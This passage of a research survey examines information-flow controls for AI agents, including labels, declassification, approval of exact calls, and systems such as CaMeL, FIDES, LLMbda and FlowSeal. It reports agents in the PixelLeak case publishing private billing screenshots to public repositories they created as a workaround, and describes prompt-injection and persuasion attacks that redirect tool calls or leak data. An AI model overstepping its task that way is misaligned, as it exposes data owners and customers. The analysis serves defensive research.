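This separates cases that look identical under a label for the whole server. But each service needs its own lookup, which has to run on every route to that service. If Ann's agent has a well-guarded GitHub tool and also a shell with her login, it can upload through the shell. A company could block GitHub uploads at the shell's proxy and require agents to use the guarded tool. Agents then couldn't push code with the ordinary commands, which developers might not accept.

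### Destinations the agent creates

An agent can create a repository a minute before it uploads a file there, so no list that a company writes in advance can include it. The system therefore needs a default for unknown destinations. The cautious default is to treat them as readable by everyone until a lookup shows otherwise, whereas an unlabelled source should count as private. A system with this default would block the PixelLeak uploads even if it failed to notice that the agent had asked for a public repository. It would also delay an upload to a new private repository until the lookup succeeded.

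The lookup is harder for personal accounts. Most of the repositories Glow found belonged to employees' own accounts, and a company administrator may have no right to inspect the private ones. A checker on the developer's laptop can use the developer's login, which has access. The best place to check is therefore probably on the laptop, before the agent uploads anything. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes how little the developers noticed, since they saw a tidy before-and-after comparison and moved on.

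A simpler rule would treat every GitHub account outside the company's organisation as public. This would have stopped most of the leaks without any lookup. It would also stop developers from sending work to their personal private repositories, but many companies would rather forbid that anyway, because the owner can invite outsiders and keeps the files after leaving the job.

### Tools that read and send in one call

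Some tools read private data and send it in a single call. One of the office scenarios by Kravchenko and colleagues has a tool, `share_legal_packet`, that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. If the agent has read nothing confidential before the call, its context label permits the email. A monitor that checks only this label approves the call and detects the ledger read only after the email has been sent.

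APPA avoids this by checking the label that the call would produce:

label to check = context label ⊕ declared label of what the tool will read

If anyone may read the context but only the finance team may read the ledger, then only the finance team may read the two combined. The outside recipient isn't on that team, so APPA refuses the call before the tool opens the ledger. When a permitted tool returns a result, APPA checks the result before the agent sees it. This second check protects later calls, but it can't undo an email that the tool has already sent if the tool read more than its description declared.

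Shell monitors don't need the description when a program reads the data on the same computer. If an agent runs a program such as gitshot to publish an image file, Flowsh records the program opening the image before the proxy forwards anything. But if an online service reads a document from its own storage and emails it, the proxy receives only a short request without the document, so the declared label is the only protection.

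### When access widens later

A lookup is accurate at the moment of the call, but access can change later. If Ann's agent puts the screenshot in her new private repository, the check passes because she is the only reader. If she makes the repository public a week later, anyone can see the billing records, even though every upload followed the rules. Inviting Carl to the repository would also expose the records, but only to him. The same problem arises when someone joins a chat channel that shows new members its old messages.

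Kravchenko and colleagues mention a widened access list only as something outside their model. When an agent widens the list, a system could treat the change like a tool that reads and sends in one call. A request to make a repository public contains no private data, but it releases every file inside. The system would therefore have to check whether the join of all those files' labels allows everyone to read them. This requires a record of what the repository contains, but Flowsh's file labels stay on the local computer when the agent uploads a file. If Ann makes the repository public herself on GitHub's website, the system has no tool call to check.

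## Leaks through choices rather than content

An agent can reveal private data through its actions, without sending any of that data. Suppose Ann tells her agent to read a client's billing record and cancel the client's slot at next week's public demo if the client is behind on payments. The cancellation contains no billing data, but anyone who can guess the reason for it learns that the client owes money.

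This is an implicit flow, because the agent's choice of action reveals the data. An explicit flow copies or rewrites data into an output, as the PixelLeak uploads did. Each kind of flow has its own security guarantee, and the one for implicit flows is much harder to provide.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for any system that takes commands from users and shows them outputs. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if nothing that G does affects what H can see. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w∖G be the same sequence without G's commands. Then for every w and every user u in H,

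outᵤ(w) = outᵤ(w∖G)

where outᵤ is what the system shows u afterwards. If Ann does not interfere with Carl, for example, Carl's screen looks the same as it would if Ann had typed nothing.

Later work applies the same idea to secret data. Two runs that start with the same public data must look the same to an outsider, no matter how their secret data differs. Ann's agent breaks this rule because changing one billing record changes whether the demo slot disappears.

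### A branch that reveals a secret

A program of two lines can reveal a secret without copying it:

```
late_notice = "no"
if client_owes_money: late_notice = "yes"
```

Here `client_owes_money` is secret and `late_notice` starts out public. A tracker can try to handle this by labelling decisions as well as data. When a secret determines which lines run next, the tracker gives the secret's label to anything those lines change. The label it keeps for this purpose is called the program-counter label.

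| Does the client owe money? | Does the second line change the variable? | Final value | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "yes" | Secret |
| No | No | "no" | Public |

If the client has paid, the change never happens, so the tracker has nothing to label. The program may then send the public value "no" to anyone, and the recipient learns that the client has paid. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Denning rewrote the example as ordinary program code in 1976. In the full version, an extra variable and a second test leave the answer public whether or not the client has paid.

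One remedy is to examine the whole program before it runs and work out what each branch could change, as SPA does with its plans. This is difficult for an agent that decides as it goes, because nobody can list the tool calls the model would have made on other data. A tracker can instead refuse to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program above would then stop at the second line if the client owed money, so an observer who noticed the stop would still learn about the debt.

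### Explicit secrecy

Taint trackers usually ignore branches. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) defines what such trackers do guarantee. The definition considers only the steps in one run of a program that changed or output data, not the decisions that led to those steps. Whether the run meets the definition depends on what the same steps would have done with different secrets.

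Costa and colleagues adapted this definition to agents. Let g be the combined effect of one run's steps on the stored data, d₁ the data at the start of that run, and d₂ any other data. The sign =L means that two sets of data have the same public parts. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₂,

d₁ =L d₂ implies g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

A run that uploads the billing file to a public page fails this test, because the same upload with different records would put different text on the page. Canceling the demo slot passes, because the cancellation has the same effect whatever the billing records contain.

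Explicit secrecy is usually a weaker guarantee than noninterference, but it can reject a harmless program that noninterference accepts. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a program that prints a secret number if it is 0 and prints 0 otherwise. The program always prints 0, so it satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because the step "print the secret number" would print something else if the number were different.

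### Why FIDES settles for less

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues write that noninterference "would be too restrictive", since it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool that may write public data after calling any tool that may read secret data. Ann's agent, for example, could not post a public bug report after opening a private file, even if Ann had dictated the text beforehand. TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise.

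FIDES also labels the agent's choice of tool, which is more than this guarantee requires. But Costa and colleagues' example confidentiality rule checks only the labels on the call's inputs. Suppose the planner reads the client's billing record and then publishes one of two public documents, each stored in its own variable. The call passes because the chosen document is public, even though the choice depended on the billing record. A rule that also checked the label on the choice would refuse the call.

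A refusal can also carry information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that a blocked call returns no data for a tracker like FIDES to label, yet the agent learns of the refusal and acts on it. The paper proposes recording the refusal as an influence on whatever the agent does next. An agent can leak this way just by being helpful. If the system refuses to send Carl the billing screenshot and the agent tells him so, Carl learns that the screen shows something he isn't allowed to see.

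### LLMbda

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a form of noninterference for agents that write and run their own code. They do this with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. An LLMbda program can send a prompt to a model and use the reply as data or code. It can also clear the conversation, or copy it for a side task and then discard the copy. These operations let a programmer write the separation between a planner and a quarantined model into the program, whereas FIDES and CaMeL build it into the system.

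Every value in LLMbda has a label, and the conversation has a context label, as in FIDES. If the model replies with code, that code runs with the context label as its program-counter label, so nothing it computes can have a less restrictive label.

In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message telling the model to set x to true. The program then asks the model for x. LLMbda stops the program at the second message, because a secret determined whether to send it and the conversation is still public. Raising the conversation's label at that point would repeat the mistake in the two-line program, because if the secret were false, the program would skip the message and the conversation would stay public.

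A model's replies are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. If two sets of inputs look the same to an observer and every run finishes, the observer must be equally likely to see any given result with either set. The theorem does not cover whether a run finishes, because a secret can affect how often the system stops a run or how often a run goes on forever.

Suppose an agent flips a coin and reports the result, but if a secret is true, a check stops every run that comes up heads:

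| | Heads | Tails | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is false | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Secret is true | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The theorem permits this difference because the two rows would match if the stopped runs had finished and reported heads. It would not permit a second row with 100% tails, since there would be no stopped runs to account for the missing heads. Formally, there must be a set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, that gives each result at least as high a probability as either row does. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found this was the wrong definition. In the coin example, it would turn the second row into 100% tails.

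They also prove a limit on the leak. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of no result in the two cases. Then

distance ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2

where the distance is half the sum of the differences between the rows, leaving out the "no result" column. In the coin example, both sides equal 25%. An agent that almost always finishes can therefore leak very little by failing.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean and also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model. The theorems therefore apply to the program that runs the agent, and they hold whatever the model replies. They still depend on correct labels and on checks at the sinks. LLMbda also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, which is not true of an agent working on live services.

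### What went wrong in CaMeL

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its designers call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in its tracking, one of which involves variables that a secret may or may not change. CaMeL raises such a variable's label only when the change happens, so an unchanged variable can reveal the secret without carrying its label. A tracker needs a rule for steps that did not run. Tests on obvious cases will not reveal that this rule is missing, because CaMeL does block an email when a secret directly determines whether the agent sends it.

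The other gap is in CaMeL's retry loop, which can ask the planner for a new program when one fails. CaMeL doesn't track labels in this loop, so the next attempt starts with clean labels even if the failure depended on a secret. Revealing whether one attempt failed would be tolerable in each run, and LLMbda allows that too, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors what it passes back to the planner after an error, which reduces the leak but has no formal guarantee.

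The same problem arises in LLMbda's own agent, Randori, because its retry loop runs inside the tracked language. One failure on real data could leave every later attempt with a restrictive label. Randori therefore tries its code on artificial data first, where it can fail and rewrite the code freely, and runs the code on real data only after it succeeds there.

### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues ran Randori three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The table shows how many runs succeeded when there were no attacks. In Prudentia, the user endorses untrusted data, but in Randori the planner decides which data its code will endorse, before it reads any of that data.

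| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 75% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

With checks on, Randori did about as well as CaMeL did with checks off, and much better than CaMeL did with checks on. But the comparison used only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 to 25 percentage points. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of its advantage may come from having fewer rules to satisfy.

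Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, which covered nine attacks on each task, repeated three times with three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's code had endorsed those contents, so the payment passed the check. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack but also the genuine task. Endorsement changes only trust labels, and Garby and colleagues prove that it can't be used to leak secrets.

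The attack results are only limited evidence that the labels work. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed an action that the agent's code would never contain, so writing the code before reading untrusted data was enough to defeat it. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. The benchmark also measures whether the agent carried out a planted instruction, not how much an observer could infer from the agent's choices, so the evidence on implicit flows comes from the proof.

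### How much a choice can carry

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

| What an observer sees | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 values | 16 | 4 bits |
| Five tool calls in a row, each to one of ten tools | 100,000 | about 16.6 bits |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

Five tool calls could therefore identify one employee out of 100,000. A one-megabyte screenshot holds about 8 million bits, so copying a file can leak far more than a few choices can. Some policies allow small answers because each one can leak only a few bits. Those bits add up, however, and an agent that gives one yes/no answer every hour can release 24 bits a day.

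The number of bits leaked is also a poor guide to the harm. A single bit can reveal whether a company is about to be sold. Averages can mislead too. Suppose that one client in a hundred is behind on payments, and that Ann's agent cancels the demo slots of those clients and no others. Watching one client's slot then yields only 0.08 bits on average, because the slot usually stays. But if the slot disappears, the probability that the client is behind on payments rises from 1% to 100% for the observer.

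### What choices reveal when nobody is signalling

An attacker who controls an agent can encode information in its choices. Planted text can also change which tool the agent calls, which is one kind of influence that Cai and colleagues look for in an agent's log.

An agent that takes a shortcut has no reason to encode data in its choices. The PixelLeak agents published the picture itself, a kind of leak that explicit secrecy rules out. Schoepe and colleagues say that ignoring implicit flows is a weakness especially when the code is malicious. For shortcuts, then, full noninterference would block a lot of ordinary work to prevent a fairly rare kind of leak.

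A shortcut can disclose a fact by accident if other people can see what the agent does. Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of planned redundancies while arranging a training course. To save money, it cancels the places booked for three people on the list. Anyone who can see the bookings may guess why. Similarly, if an agent reads that a client's contract will not be renewed and deletes the client's shared folder, the client could find out before anyone tells them.

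The name of a public repository is a simpler case, because the agent writes the name and the context label applies to it. But the name becomes public when the agent creates the repository, before it uploads any files. A system that checks only uploads would let an agent create an empty public repository called `acme-refund-dispute`, which reveals that there is a dispute.

For most tools, it's probably enough to check outgoing data. For the few whose use is visible to outsiders, such as those that book, cancel, delete or create something in a shared place, a system could also check the label on the agent's decision against the people who will see the result. In the training example, the decision would carry the label of the redundancy list, so the system would ask before giving up the places. Hiding private data from the planner would reduce interruptions.

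Most of these models leave out timing and message size. Costa and colleagues exclude both from their guarantee, and the LLMbda theorem covers a program's results but not how long it takes to produce them. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude anything users learn other than through the system's own outputs, or infer by combining facts they are allowed to know. Encryption usually hides a message's content but not its approximate length, so someone watching the network might be able to tell a short comment from a batch of screenshots. An agent doesn't need such signals to finish a task, so they matter mainly when someone is watching for them.

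## Releasing data on purpose

A system that reveals nothing about its secrets is often useless. A login page has to reject a wrong password, which reveals that the guess was wrong. A report of the average salary depends on every salary in the database. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, uses these examples to explain why systems need declassification, a permitted exception that releases data to people its label excludes.

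Agents need such exceptions too. *Flowsh* describes a test run in which an agent found a meeting date in an email that the invitees could not read. The agent asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation, and the run failed because the test had no user to answer. The invitees needed the date, but a readers check alone cannot distinguish sending it to them from publishing Ann's billing screenshot, so a system needs further rules.

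### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort these rules by the question they answer: what, who, where or when.

Suppose Ann's company lets its agents tell the sales team whether a client owes money, but not how much. This is a rule about what an agent may release. To state it exactly, write m ~ n if the permitted fact is the same for balances m and n. The rule then requires that

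if m ~ n, then output(m) = output(n)

Debts of £500 and £90,000 are equivalent here, because the client owes money in both cases. An agent that writes "they owe a lot" breaks the rule, since it would not write that about £500. The rule would be noninterference if all balances were equivalent, and it would let the agent release the exact figure if each balance were equivalent only to itself.

Such a rule can fail if the wrong person controls the requests. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may record up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits the shop records gets the whole number after a few purchases. So a system also needs a rule about who controls a release. Some systems write an owner into each label and let only that owner release the data. If the billing team owned the records in the screenshot, Ann's agent could not publish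 them on her authority.

A rule about where data may leave requires every release to go through one part of the system. For example, Ann's agent might be allowed to pass the screenshot to a tool that blanks out customer details, and the tool might be allowed to publish the result, but the agent may not publish the screenshot directly. This is the kind of exception to transitivity that Sandhu described, so the system has to make sure that the image went through the tool.

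Under a timing rule, Marco may see Priya's sales figures once the company has announced its results. Such a rule can also make one release depend on another. For example, a company might let an agent publish an encrypted file or its key, but not both.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose tests for any set of release rules. One is that a permitted release must not hide another leak. If Ann lets her agent publish a redacted screenshot, that permission should not cover a caption that names the client. They don't address why someone releases data, because they think that question belongs to the design of the software, before anyone writes code. But an agent makes many of its release decisions while it runs.

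### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed a rule about who controls a release. Attackers may see what a system releases, but they must not be able to affect it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the rule with a short program. With names that suit Ann's agent, it reads:

```
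if send_report:
    public_page = declassify(billing_summary)
```

The `declassify` operation changes the data's label, not the data. Attackers could control whether the release happens by changing `send_report`, or what it contains by copying another secret into `billing_summary`. The release is robust if they can do neither.

The general test compares a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who also interferes. For any two possible secrets s₁ and s₂,

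if a passive attacker cannot tell s₁ from s₂, then no active attacker can

An active attacker can interfere with an agent through untrusted data. Suppose Ann asks her agent to email a billing summary to a client's accountant, whom the label excludes. If the agent has read only Ann's request and the company's own files, the system allows the email. If the agent has also read a web page, the system stops and asks, because text planted on the page could have prompted the email or changed its recipient.

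This can be too strict. The accountant's address is untrusted if it comes from an email the accountant sent, even if Ann recognises it. Myers and colleagues therefore allow endorsement, as Prudentia does. Ann could endorse the address and leave the rest of the email untrusted.

Robust declassification was not meant to decide whether a release is a good idea. Myers and colleagues explain that it reduces the problem to whether the system releases the right data when the attacker does nothing. Sabelfeld and Sands say more bluntly that the rule "accepts any leak as intended unless the active attacker may affect it". In PixelLeak, no attacker did anything, so the rule does not determine whether any of the leaked data should have been released.

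### Four policies for one upload

Costa and colleagues describe two checks that a policy can apply before an agent sends data out: the readers check and a trust check, which passes if nothing untrusted influenced the call. A policy can use one check alone, accept a call that passes either, or require both.

Suppose Ann's agent has read her request and the private code, and has taken the billing screenshot. Its context is trusted and private, and the screenshot's readers set is {Ann, Ben, Dana}. The agent then tries to upload the image to a new public repository, as the PixelLeak agents did. The table also shows what would happen if the agent had first read a stranger's web page, and if it had chosen a private repository that only Ann, Ben and Dana can open.

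| Policy | Public repository, trusted context | Public repository, after the stranger's page | Private repository, trusted context | Private repository, after the stranger's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers check only | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Trust check only | Allow: the image leaks | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Either check is enough | Allow: the image leaks | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
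| Both checks required | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

Of the four policies, only those that always apply the readers check stop the leak. All four would stop the same upload if the agent had read the stranger's page first, even though that page has nothing to do with the shortcut.

Allowing a call that passes either check blocks the fewest calls. A call is blocked only if it would send data to unauthorised people and an attacker might have caused it, which makes this policy attractive against prompt injection. It is equivalent to the readers check with an exception for trusted contexts. The policy tested in *Flowsh* and Microsoft's sample policy for Teams both work this way.

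Microsoft describes a similar rule for coding assistants. The rule stops an agent from posting publicly if its context is both untrusted and private, but lets an agent that works only on private repositories finish without interruption. Because GitHub's server labels private files as trusted, the rule would not stop an agent in the same situation as those in PixelLeak.

Even Microsoft's example of Priya and Marco works only without the exception for colleagues. If a mail tool used the sample Teams policy and trusted emails from colleagues, the agent could send Marco the sales figures without asking Alex.

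Costa and colleagues defend the exception by arguing that releases in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". That is reasonable if only an attacker can cause an unintended release, but they note in their threat model that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. Microsoft likewise advises designers to assume that a model's mistake can trigger any action the agent is able to take for a user.

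The exception is also looser for agents than for the programs that Myers and colleagues studied. In those programs, data can leave only where a programmer has written `declassify` into the code, so a reviewer can find and question every release. A reviewer can't list an agent's releases in advance, because the model chooses its tool calls as it works, and in a trusted context any call that sends data can act as a release. The rule still controls who can influence a release, but it no longer limits where one can happen.

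### What the exception buys

The tests of Flowsh suggest why designers keep the exception. Five of the 17 knowledge tasks involved private data and only trusted sources. In one, the agent had to implement a feature that colleagues had described in a chat and then open a pull request. The agent completed all 15 runs of these five tasks with no approval requests.

The agent had more trouble with tasks that mixed private and untrusted data. With an ideal user answering requests, it completed 21 of 27 runs and needed 2.48 approvals per completed task. All 52 approval requests that Flowsh made in the ordinary knowledge tasks came from this group.

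A company can switch off the exception in Flowsh by deleting one entry from the list of safe network requests. According to *Flowsh*, this would also catch leaks that the model itself causes, for example by mistake or under pressure to reach a goal. However, harmless work may then need more approvals, and the agent may complete fewer tasks when nobody is there to approve.

The researchers did not run the tasks without the exception, so nobody knows how many of the 15 runs depended on it. The mixed tasks give a rough idea of how many approvals would be needed without it. The exception stops applying once an agent has read untrusted data, so the readers check already applied to private data in those tasks. Two or three approvals per task is plausible, but some of the requests in the mixed tasks may have concerned protected files instead.

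A company can keep the exception for some destinations and drop it for others. Flowsh accepts different rules for different servers, so the exception could apply only to the company's own. Per-server rules are too coarse for GitHub, where public and private repositories share an address. A policy that looked up who can read the destination could keep the exception when the extra readers are colleagues and require permission when they include the public. Ann's agent could then still show Carl the billing screen without permission, but it would need permission to publish the screenshot. This is probably a better default for coding agents than Microsoft's sample policy.

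### Small typed answers

Often the recipient needs only a fact from the private data. Carl isn't allowed to see the billing screen, but he may need to know whether the fix worked. A quarantined model can look at the screenshot and return yes or no.

FIDES makes the form of an answer part of its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no → a choice from a fixed list → free text

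The answer about the fix has the label ({Ann, Ben, Dana}, yes/no). A policy can let Carl see this answer but block any free text from the same image. The software restricts the quarantined model's output to yes or no, so the reply cannot contain a customer's name.

The same method works in the other direction, when an agent needs a fact from an untrusted source. In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, a support agent has to read a public page about a fault. A child branch reads the page and returns only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and the name of a component. Their system, APPA, also accepts bounded numbers and short lists in this format, but no free text.

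Neither system can determine from the format whether an answer is harmless. "Did the fix work?" and "Is this client behind on payments?" both have one-bit answers, but only the second answer is confidential. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore require whoever deploys the agent to state which readers an answer may reach, even when its format is valid. The answer may also be false, since a child branch that has followed planted text can return any value on the list.

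FIDES labels also don't record how many yes/no answers a context contains. The join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label, so a context with twenty such answers can have the same type as a context with one. A company that wants to limit the total has to count the answers separately.

### Sanitisers

A sanitiser is a program that makes a safer copy of data, for example by removing passwords or names. In APPA, each sanitiser has a declared range of labels it may accept and less restrictive labels it may give its output. The original keeps its label, so only the copy can be shared more widely.

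For Ann's screenshot, a sanitiser could blank out the table of customer records and leave the header and buttons that the reviewers want to check. The copy could then have the label {Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana}, and the agent could attach it to the pull request. The company has to trust the sanitiser completely. If a later version of the screen also shows the client's name in the header, a sanitiser that looks only at the table will leave the name visible, and the copy will still get the less restrictive label.

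Ann's agent could avoid the release by filling the screen with invented records. If the command that takes the picture never opens the real database, the image doesn't inherit the restrictions on the billing records. The reviewers would lose little, since they want to check the layout.

### Approving one exact call

Sometimes the agent has to send the actual private data. Reading more data cannot fix a failed readers check, so something outside the model has to permit the release.

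In APPA, this permission comes from an authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model. The company registers in advance what each authority may approve. A team leader, for example, might be able to add colleagues as readers but not the public. APPA then handles a release in five steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the readers check fails.
2. APPA writes out the exact call with all its inputs.
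3. The authority approves or rejects that text.
4. If the authority approves, APPA runs the call and uses up the approval in the same step.
5. The context label stays as it was.

Suppose Ben approves attaching `#screenshot_0` to pull request 212, where Carl can see it. The agent cannot use that approval to attach a newer screenshot, upload the same image to a public repository, or repeat the call the next day. A child branch cannot use the approval either, and the model cannot forge an approval or alter the call after Ben has seen it.

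Broader permissions are often open to interpretation. If Ann allows her agent to "share screenshots with reviewers", the agent could decide that posting them to a public repository counts. Approving one exact call prevents this. The approval also covers the caption and the file name, so Ben has a chance to notice if either reveals too much.

The drawback is that each release needs a new decision. Saved decisions, like those in GAAP, work better for routine disclosures, such as giving an airline a passport number, than for a coding agent's screenshots, which differ every time.

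APPA also shows the agent what would make a refused call acceptable, such as an approval, a sanitiser or an earlier step the agent skipped. When the researchers removed this advice, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on their office tasks fell from 88% to 35%. No attacks succeeded in these tests, with or without the advice.

### A separate model as the judge

A second model can also judge releases. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that handle requests from outsiders. Users register each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. Ordinary code then intercepts every call that writes or shares something, allowing calls to trusted recipients and blocking calls to banned ones. A separate model judges calls to unknown recipients.

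This judge sees the records that the agent may have used and the text it proposes to send, but not the agent's conversation. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED and gives no reason, since a reason could itself reveal something. The rule for content c and destination d is

allow if label(c) → label(d), or if judge(c, d) = SAFE

Keeping the judge away from the conversation matters because the tested attacks worked by persuasion. An outsider made a disclosure look like routine work, so the assistant did not recognise it as a disclosure. Under three new attacks of this kind, five defences that relied on instructions or on a model's reading of the exchange leaked 13.3% to 89.9% of the sensitive items, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3%. Across all eight attacks in the study, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3%.

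Shim and colleagues then removed parts of FlowSeal and repeated one of the attacks:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent about the system | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No judge, unknown recipients allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No judge, unknown recipients refused | 1.3% | 0% |

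The last two rows show why the system needs the judge. Without it, the system had to either release too much data or refuse to send anything to unknown recipients, which made the assistant useless.

The 72.4% is close to the 75.9% of the best rival defence, but it is little evidence of how well FlowSeal handles deliberate releases, because none of those ordinary tasks called for sensitive data. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate need for the records and their owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal is much worse at completing such legitimate disclosures than at stopping bad ones. It completed only 32.7% of the legitimate disclosures, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the rivals. Shim and colleagues attribute this to its agent asking for consent less often. It made 0.71 requests per run while the others made between 0.92 and 1.01, but that gap seems too small to account for the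 whole difference.

The comparison also left out FIDES. It uses ordinary code to enforce its policies, but Shim and colleagues wrongly describe it as relying on the model to enforce them.

FlowSeal would be useful against shortcuts because it has no exception for trusted contexts. Its judge would examine Ann's upload even though no outsider had asked for anything. The judge would need to read images, and someone would have to register the billing records first. FlowSeal's proof guarantees that no protected record reaches an outsider unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE, and Shim and colleagues report that paraphrased data is its main weakness. The judge checks only whether the output draws on protected records, so a person must still decide whether Ann has a good reason to share them.

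### What people do with approval requests

*Flowsh* cites Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful user would also accept almost every request if almost all of them were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the user accepts 930. The 70 rejected requests could include all of the dangerous ones or none of them.

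The decline in attention that Anthropic also reported is more worrying. Microsoft also warns that constant approvals make users less vigilant. Dropping the exception for trusted contexts could therefore make Ann pay less attention to the question that matters, in addition to taking up her time with extra ones. The approval results do not capture this effect because the ideal user in the Flowsh tests never tires.

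When Ann gets a request, she usually sees a command and decides whether to run it. It might help if the request named the new readers, as Microsoft's sample policy does. Ann could then see, for example, that anyone on the internet would be able to view billing records that only she, Ben and Dana may read. She could judge that without understanding the command, and the request would look different from the ones she usually accepts.

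Nobody has yet shown that people decide better when they see the list of new readers. *Flowsh* raises the same question about AI models that approve calls on a user's behalf. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work. A useful experiment would mix a few leaks like PixelLeak into a long series of ordinary requests and compare how many leaks developers catch with and without the list.

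## What a label cannot say about intent

When Ben approves an upload, he can ask why the agent wants to make it. A label check has no such information. In its simplest form, it uses the labels on the data and the readers of the destination. Costa and colleagues note that a checker could also keep the labelled conversation and the list of earlier actions, and test conditions over those. Even then, purpose is missing. The argument has two premises:

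1. A flow policy computes its answer from the labels on the data, the destination and the history of tool calls.
2. Two actions can have the same labels, destination and history but different purposes.

The policy must therefore return the same decision for both actions. If the labels are ℓ, the destination is d and the history is h, that decision is P(ℓ, d, h), regardless of the intent behind either action.

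The argument's weak point is the word "history", because a full conversation history includes the user's request. If the checker could read the request, two actions with different purposes would often have different histories. But a label check uses only the request's labels, which are "trusted" and "public" for nearly every request. The argument does not apply to a system that infers a policy from the request, but such a system needs a model to interpret the request, and the model may misread it.

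### Two uploads of the same picture

Suppose Ann's team has redesigned a login page in the private repository. A screenshot of the page shows no customer data, but it has the repository's readers set, {Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana}. On Monday, Ann asks her agent to post a screenshot of the page online for a public demonstration, which she has the authority to do. On Tuesday, she asks it to show the page to the reviewers, but the agent's command for pull requests accepts only text. Both times, the agent takes the screenshot, creates a public repository and uploads the image.

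| Policy | Monday: public demonstration | Tuesday: workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Readers check | Refuse, wrongly | Refuse |
| Readers check with an exception for trusted contexts | Allow | Allow, wrongly |

Each policy is right on one day and wrong on the other. Finer labels would not help, because the picture would have the same label on both days. Ann's intention can change the checker's inputs only if she expresses it as a label or an approval, either by marking Monday's picture as public or by approving that one upload.

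The problem is older than AI agents. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospital staff use medical records for purposes such as treatment and billing, but not for gossip. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing point out that a physician may do the same things for different purposes. So an auditor who sees only the actions can never be sure of the purpose.

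### Four meanings of intent

In a case like PixelLeak, "intent" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | The billing screenshots | What a label can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | A picture that reviewers could see | A trust label can rule out instructions from outsiders |
| What the user would have accepted | Probably not a public page | Nothing |
| Why the agent acted | To get the picture to the reviewers | Nothing |
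| What the data's owner agreed to | Almost certainly not publication | A readers set can list the permitted recipients |

Heaton writes that the agents were "doing what they were asked, as helpfully as they could". That is fair if "asked" refers to the goal, but nobody had asked for a public repository. A trust label can show that no outsider's text influenced the upload, but not whether the upload matches the request.

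It is harder still to know what the user would have accepted, because nobody asked. Glow calls it "common sense" that screenshots of unreleased internal work should not be where anyone can see them. Most developers would probably agree, but a checker can't apply a rule that nobody has written down, and the exception for trusted contexts only assumes the user's consent.

When people ask whether an agent misbehaved, they usually take "intent" to mean the agent's reason for acting. The reasoning that Glow recorded is some evidence of that reason, but not proof.

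Labels are best at representing the owner's agreement. The billing records belonged to the manufacturer or its customer, so the consent of the developer who gave the task would not have made the upload acceptable. A readers set can represent what the owner agreed to, provided the owner had a say in it. But it lists only people, so it can't express conditions such as "only to resolve a billing dispute".

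### Purpose as part of a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), a fuller version of their work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing define an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. Their example is a physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician X-rays a patient at the hospital and sends the record to the practice. This referral could be for treatment, which the rules permit, or for the physician's own profit, which they don't.

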